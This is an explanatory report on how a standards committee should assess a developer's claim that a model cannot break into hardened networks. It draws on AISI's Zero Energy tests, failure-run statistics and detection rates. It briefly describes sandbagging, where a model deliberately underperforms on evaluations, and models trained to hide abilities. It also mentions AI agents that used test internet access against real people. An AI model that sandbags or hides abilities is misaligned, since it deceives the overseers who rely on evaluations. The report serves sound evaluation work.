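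The test resembles one run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI built a simulated network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted way in, and tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

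### Narrow the claim first

"Serious cyberattack" is too vague to test. OpenAI gives a more exact definition of a Critical level of cyber ability. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. A developer who wants to rule out the Critical level therefore has to rule out both abilities, but a test on one simulated network mainly covers the second.

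The committee also has to connect the claim to the test, by working from possible harms to the tasks needed to cause them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does this for cyberattacks and lists what could make each step fail, such as that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly.

The template uses tests for familiar kinds of attack and relies on monitoring after release for new kinds, which were still speculative in 2024. That division is now harder to defend because AISI found that the Astra models did original security research to get into Zero Energy.

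The committee narrows the question to whether this version of the model, without safeguards or human help, can break into a hardened network when given only a general goal. The study with security specialists instead measures how much the model helps a skilled person. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI did not measure that on Zero Energy either. Before looking at any numbers, the committee can therefore refuse to let the test replace the study.

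### What 299 failures can show

Even in a perfect test, a model that sometimes succeeds could fail every run by chance. If it succeeds in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, about 3/n for large n.

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate | Cost at $168 a run |
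|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | Almost 100% | $2,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 99% | $9,900 |
| 299 | 1% | 63% | $50,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% | $500,000 |

The cost per run is the median Zorz reports for GPT-6.2 Astra breaking into Zero Energy. Failed runs could cost more if they use their whole budget.

Because an attacker can keep trying, the committee should estimate how many attempts a realistic attacker could make and base the number of test runs on that estimate.

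Only completed runs should count. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs, and AISI did not count it as a failure. A developer that wants to show inability would benefit from counting such runs as failures. If 20 of the 299 runs had crashed, the other 279 would not quite support a limit of 1%.

### More runs do not make up for a weak test

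The upper limit assumes that every run gave the model a fair chance to show the ability. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked, as well as how many patients it studied.

A time limit that is too short can by itself make a test miss an ability the model has. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run took 15.4 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded 12 failures instead of 12 successes.

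Repeating a test with such a flaw doesn't help much. Suppose the set-up suits half of the models that have the ability, and these succeed in 10% of runs. The others never succeed, because the test always stops them too early. After 59 runs, the evaluators will almost certainly have found the ability in every model that the set-up suits, but even after 2,995 runs they will have missed it in all the others. The detection rate, meaning the share of capable models in which the whole test produces at least one success, therefore stays at 50%.

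The committee can calculate how much doubt this leaves. Suppose it starts with a 30% chance that the model has the ability, defined as succeeding in at least 1% of runs under good conditions. Out of 100 such models, 30 would have the ability, and a test with an 80% detection rate would find it in 24 of them. The other 76 models would have no successes in the test, but six of them, or about 8%, would have the ability. With a 50% detection rate, the test would miss 15 of the 30, and about 18% of the negative results would be wrong.

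Goemans and colleagues give two main reasons why an evaluation might understate a model's ability. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have deliberately held back, which researchers call sandbagging. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts and tools, and to train the model on similar tasks, until further effort brings little gain. They then want outsiders to review the records.

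The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check records of failed runs for refusals, misunderstood instructions and formatting errors. It also warns that a provider may be running a degraded copy of the model, which evaluators can often detect by comparing a few scores with published ones. A run that failed for any of these reasons is not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

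Safety precautions can also weaken a test. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests because real attackers have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened the controls after AI agents used that access to act against real people. The models had no internet access on Zero Energy. This precaution is sensible, but a model that fails offline might succeed with information from the web. Evaluators can provide offline copies of the manuals and software an attacker would download, or state the restriction in the claim.

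### Measure the detection rate on models that have the ability

The developer can measure the detection rate by running its test on models known to have the ability. If the test finds the ability in eight of ten such models, the best estimate of the rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 49% at 95% confidence. The committee therefore cannot tell whether the remaining chance that the developer's own model has the ability is 8% or 18%.

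If the test found the ability in 29 out of 29 independent cases, the committee could be 95% confident that the detection rate was above 90%. At a detection rate of 90%, a negative result would leave about a 4% chance that the model has the ability.

Finding 29 independent cases is difficult. The two Astra models broke into Zero Energy 23 times in total, but they count as only two closely related cases, because a set-up that suits one probably suits the other. More cases could come from models trained to hide an ability, such as those in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which withhold software flaws that are hard to find. But if one team trains all the models the same way, a single trick may expose them all. Several unrelated teams should therefore create the cases, and the developer should not see them while improving its test.

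Even 29 well-made cases may not represent the models that matter, because a model is included only if somebody already knows it has the ability. If every existing test misses the ability in some model, nobody will include that model, so the measured detection rate will probably be too high.

A test's detection rate could also fall when evaluators move from familiar cases to new ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar drop in a measure of the model's ability. The model scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

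An earlier test of GPT-6 Astra shows that a negative result can mislead. In September 2026 the security company Irregular tried the model on a range of targets, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. By December AISI had reported that the same model broke into a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. Irregular's targets may have been harder, or AISI may have given the model more time and better tools. Either way, a standard that had recorded the September result as "cannot attack hardened networks" would have been proved wrong within three months.

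### How soon a result goes out of date

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). In about four months, OpenAI's models had gone from never getting into the network to always getting in. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, and AISI's chief executive had expected the test to last a lot longer.

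A new version of the same model can also change the test result. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also broke into a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had managed this. A claim of inability should therefore name the exact version and lapse when the developer changes it.

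The committee should also change its starting assumption for the next model in a series. Suppose a successor to GPT-6.2 Astra fails the test. If the committee thought beforehand that there was a 90% chance the model had the ability, and the detection rate is 80%, there is still a 64% chance that the model has the ability and the test missed it.

To allow for progress, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin. One way to create a margin is to require the model to fail an easier test as well. GPT-5.6 Sol would not have met that requirement, since it averaged 94% on Irregular's simpler network attack tasks and so already had many of the necessary skills. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded on Zero Energy with more time or different prompts.

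### How a set-up error affects the claim

AISI misconfigured Zero Energy, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended, although they still had no login details. The successes are therefore good evidence that the Astra models can take over a network once they have a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

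The same error makes Sol's failure slightly stronger evidence of inability, because Sol failed despite a head start. The committee therefore has to ask whether each feature of a test made the task easier or harder.

| Feature of Zero Energy | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extra access at the start | Weaker evidence that it could get in from outside | Stronger evidence of inability |
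| No security team responding | Weaker evidence about live company networks | Stronger evidence of inability |
| No internet access | Stronger evidence of ability | Weaker evidence of inability |
| Safeguards switched off | No evidence that the public version would do it | Stronger evidence, since safeguards did not cause the failure |

AISI also had not planted a way into the network, so if it had tested only Sol, nobody could have told whether Sol lacked the ability or the task was impossible. The Astra models' successes showed that the task was possible, at least with the extra access. Once AISI has corrected the error, a failure from outside the network will be weak evidence that a model lacks the ability until some model or human team has succeeded from there.

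### The committee's decision

The committee accepts the test as useful but rejects the developer's claim. Its decision, with illustrative figures, looks like this.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out whether the model, without safeguards or human help, can break into a hardened network when given only a general goal |
| Permitted claim | "This version did not succeed in 299 completed runs of this test", followed by the detection rate and its lower limit |
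| Conditions | Another model or a human team has solved the same task; runs may last twice as long as the median known success; outsiders read the failed runs; the developer reports every set-up error |
| Credit | Supporting information, so the developer may not drop any existing check |
| Evidence still required | Trials by outside evaluators on 29 independent models with the ability; failure on an easier version of the network |
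| Document | Technical report |
| Expiry | After three months, or as soon as the developer changes the model or gives it more powerful tools |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A success in any comparable test or in real use; an error that made the test harder; evidence that the model held back |

The developer may report what happened in the test but may not claim that the model "cannot" do something. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were not yet good enough to rule out a particular harmful ability, and the developer's detection rate is too uncertain to justify an exception here.

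A technical report cannot set requirements, so for now the conditions apply only to developers who want the committee to include their results. The short expiry is consistent with practice in older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that engineers there maintain a system's safety argument from the start of development until they take the system out of service.

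Withdrawal is useful only if somebody can act on it. Goemans and colleagues ask developers for a plan to take the model offline quickly if the safety argument fails. They point out that this does not work if anyone can download the model's weights, because others may already have copies. The committee should therefore state in the report that a result with a three-month expiry is a poor basis for releasing a model's weights.

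The developer has spent about $50,000 on runs and may complain that it still has to do everything it did before. The detection rate is a weaker part of its case than the runs. Spending ten times as much on the same test would lower the limit on the success rate from 1% to 0.1% without improving the detection rate, so most of the next budget should go on known cases.

Suppose it follows that advice. Outside evaluators use its written procedure to test 29 independent models that have the ability, and find it in all of them. The developer's model also fails the easier version of the network. If the committee's starting figure of 30% was right, the chance that the developer's model has the ability is now about 4%. Other teams have also shown that they can use the procedure. The committee would then accept the result as an addition to existing evidence and publish a technical specification that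 makes the conditions compulsory. The study with security specialists would still be necessary.

If the evaluators had missed the ability in one of the 29 models, the lower limit on the detection rate would have been about 85%, below the committee's illustrative pass mark of 90%. The result would have remained supporting information. To reach the pass mark, the developer would have needed 45 successes in 46 cases.
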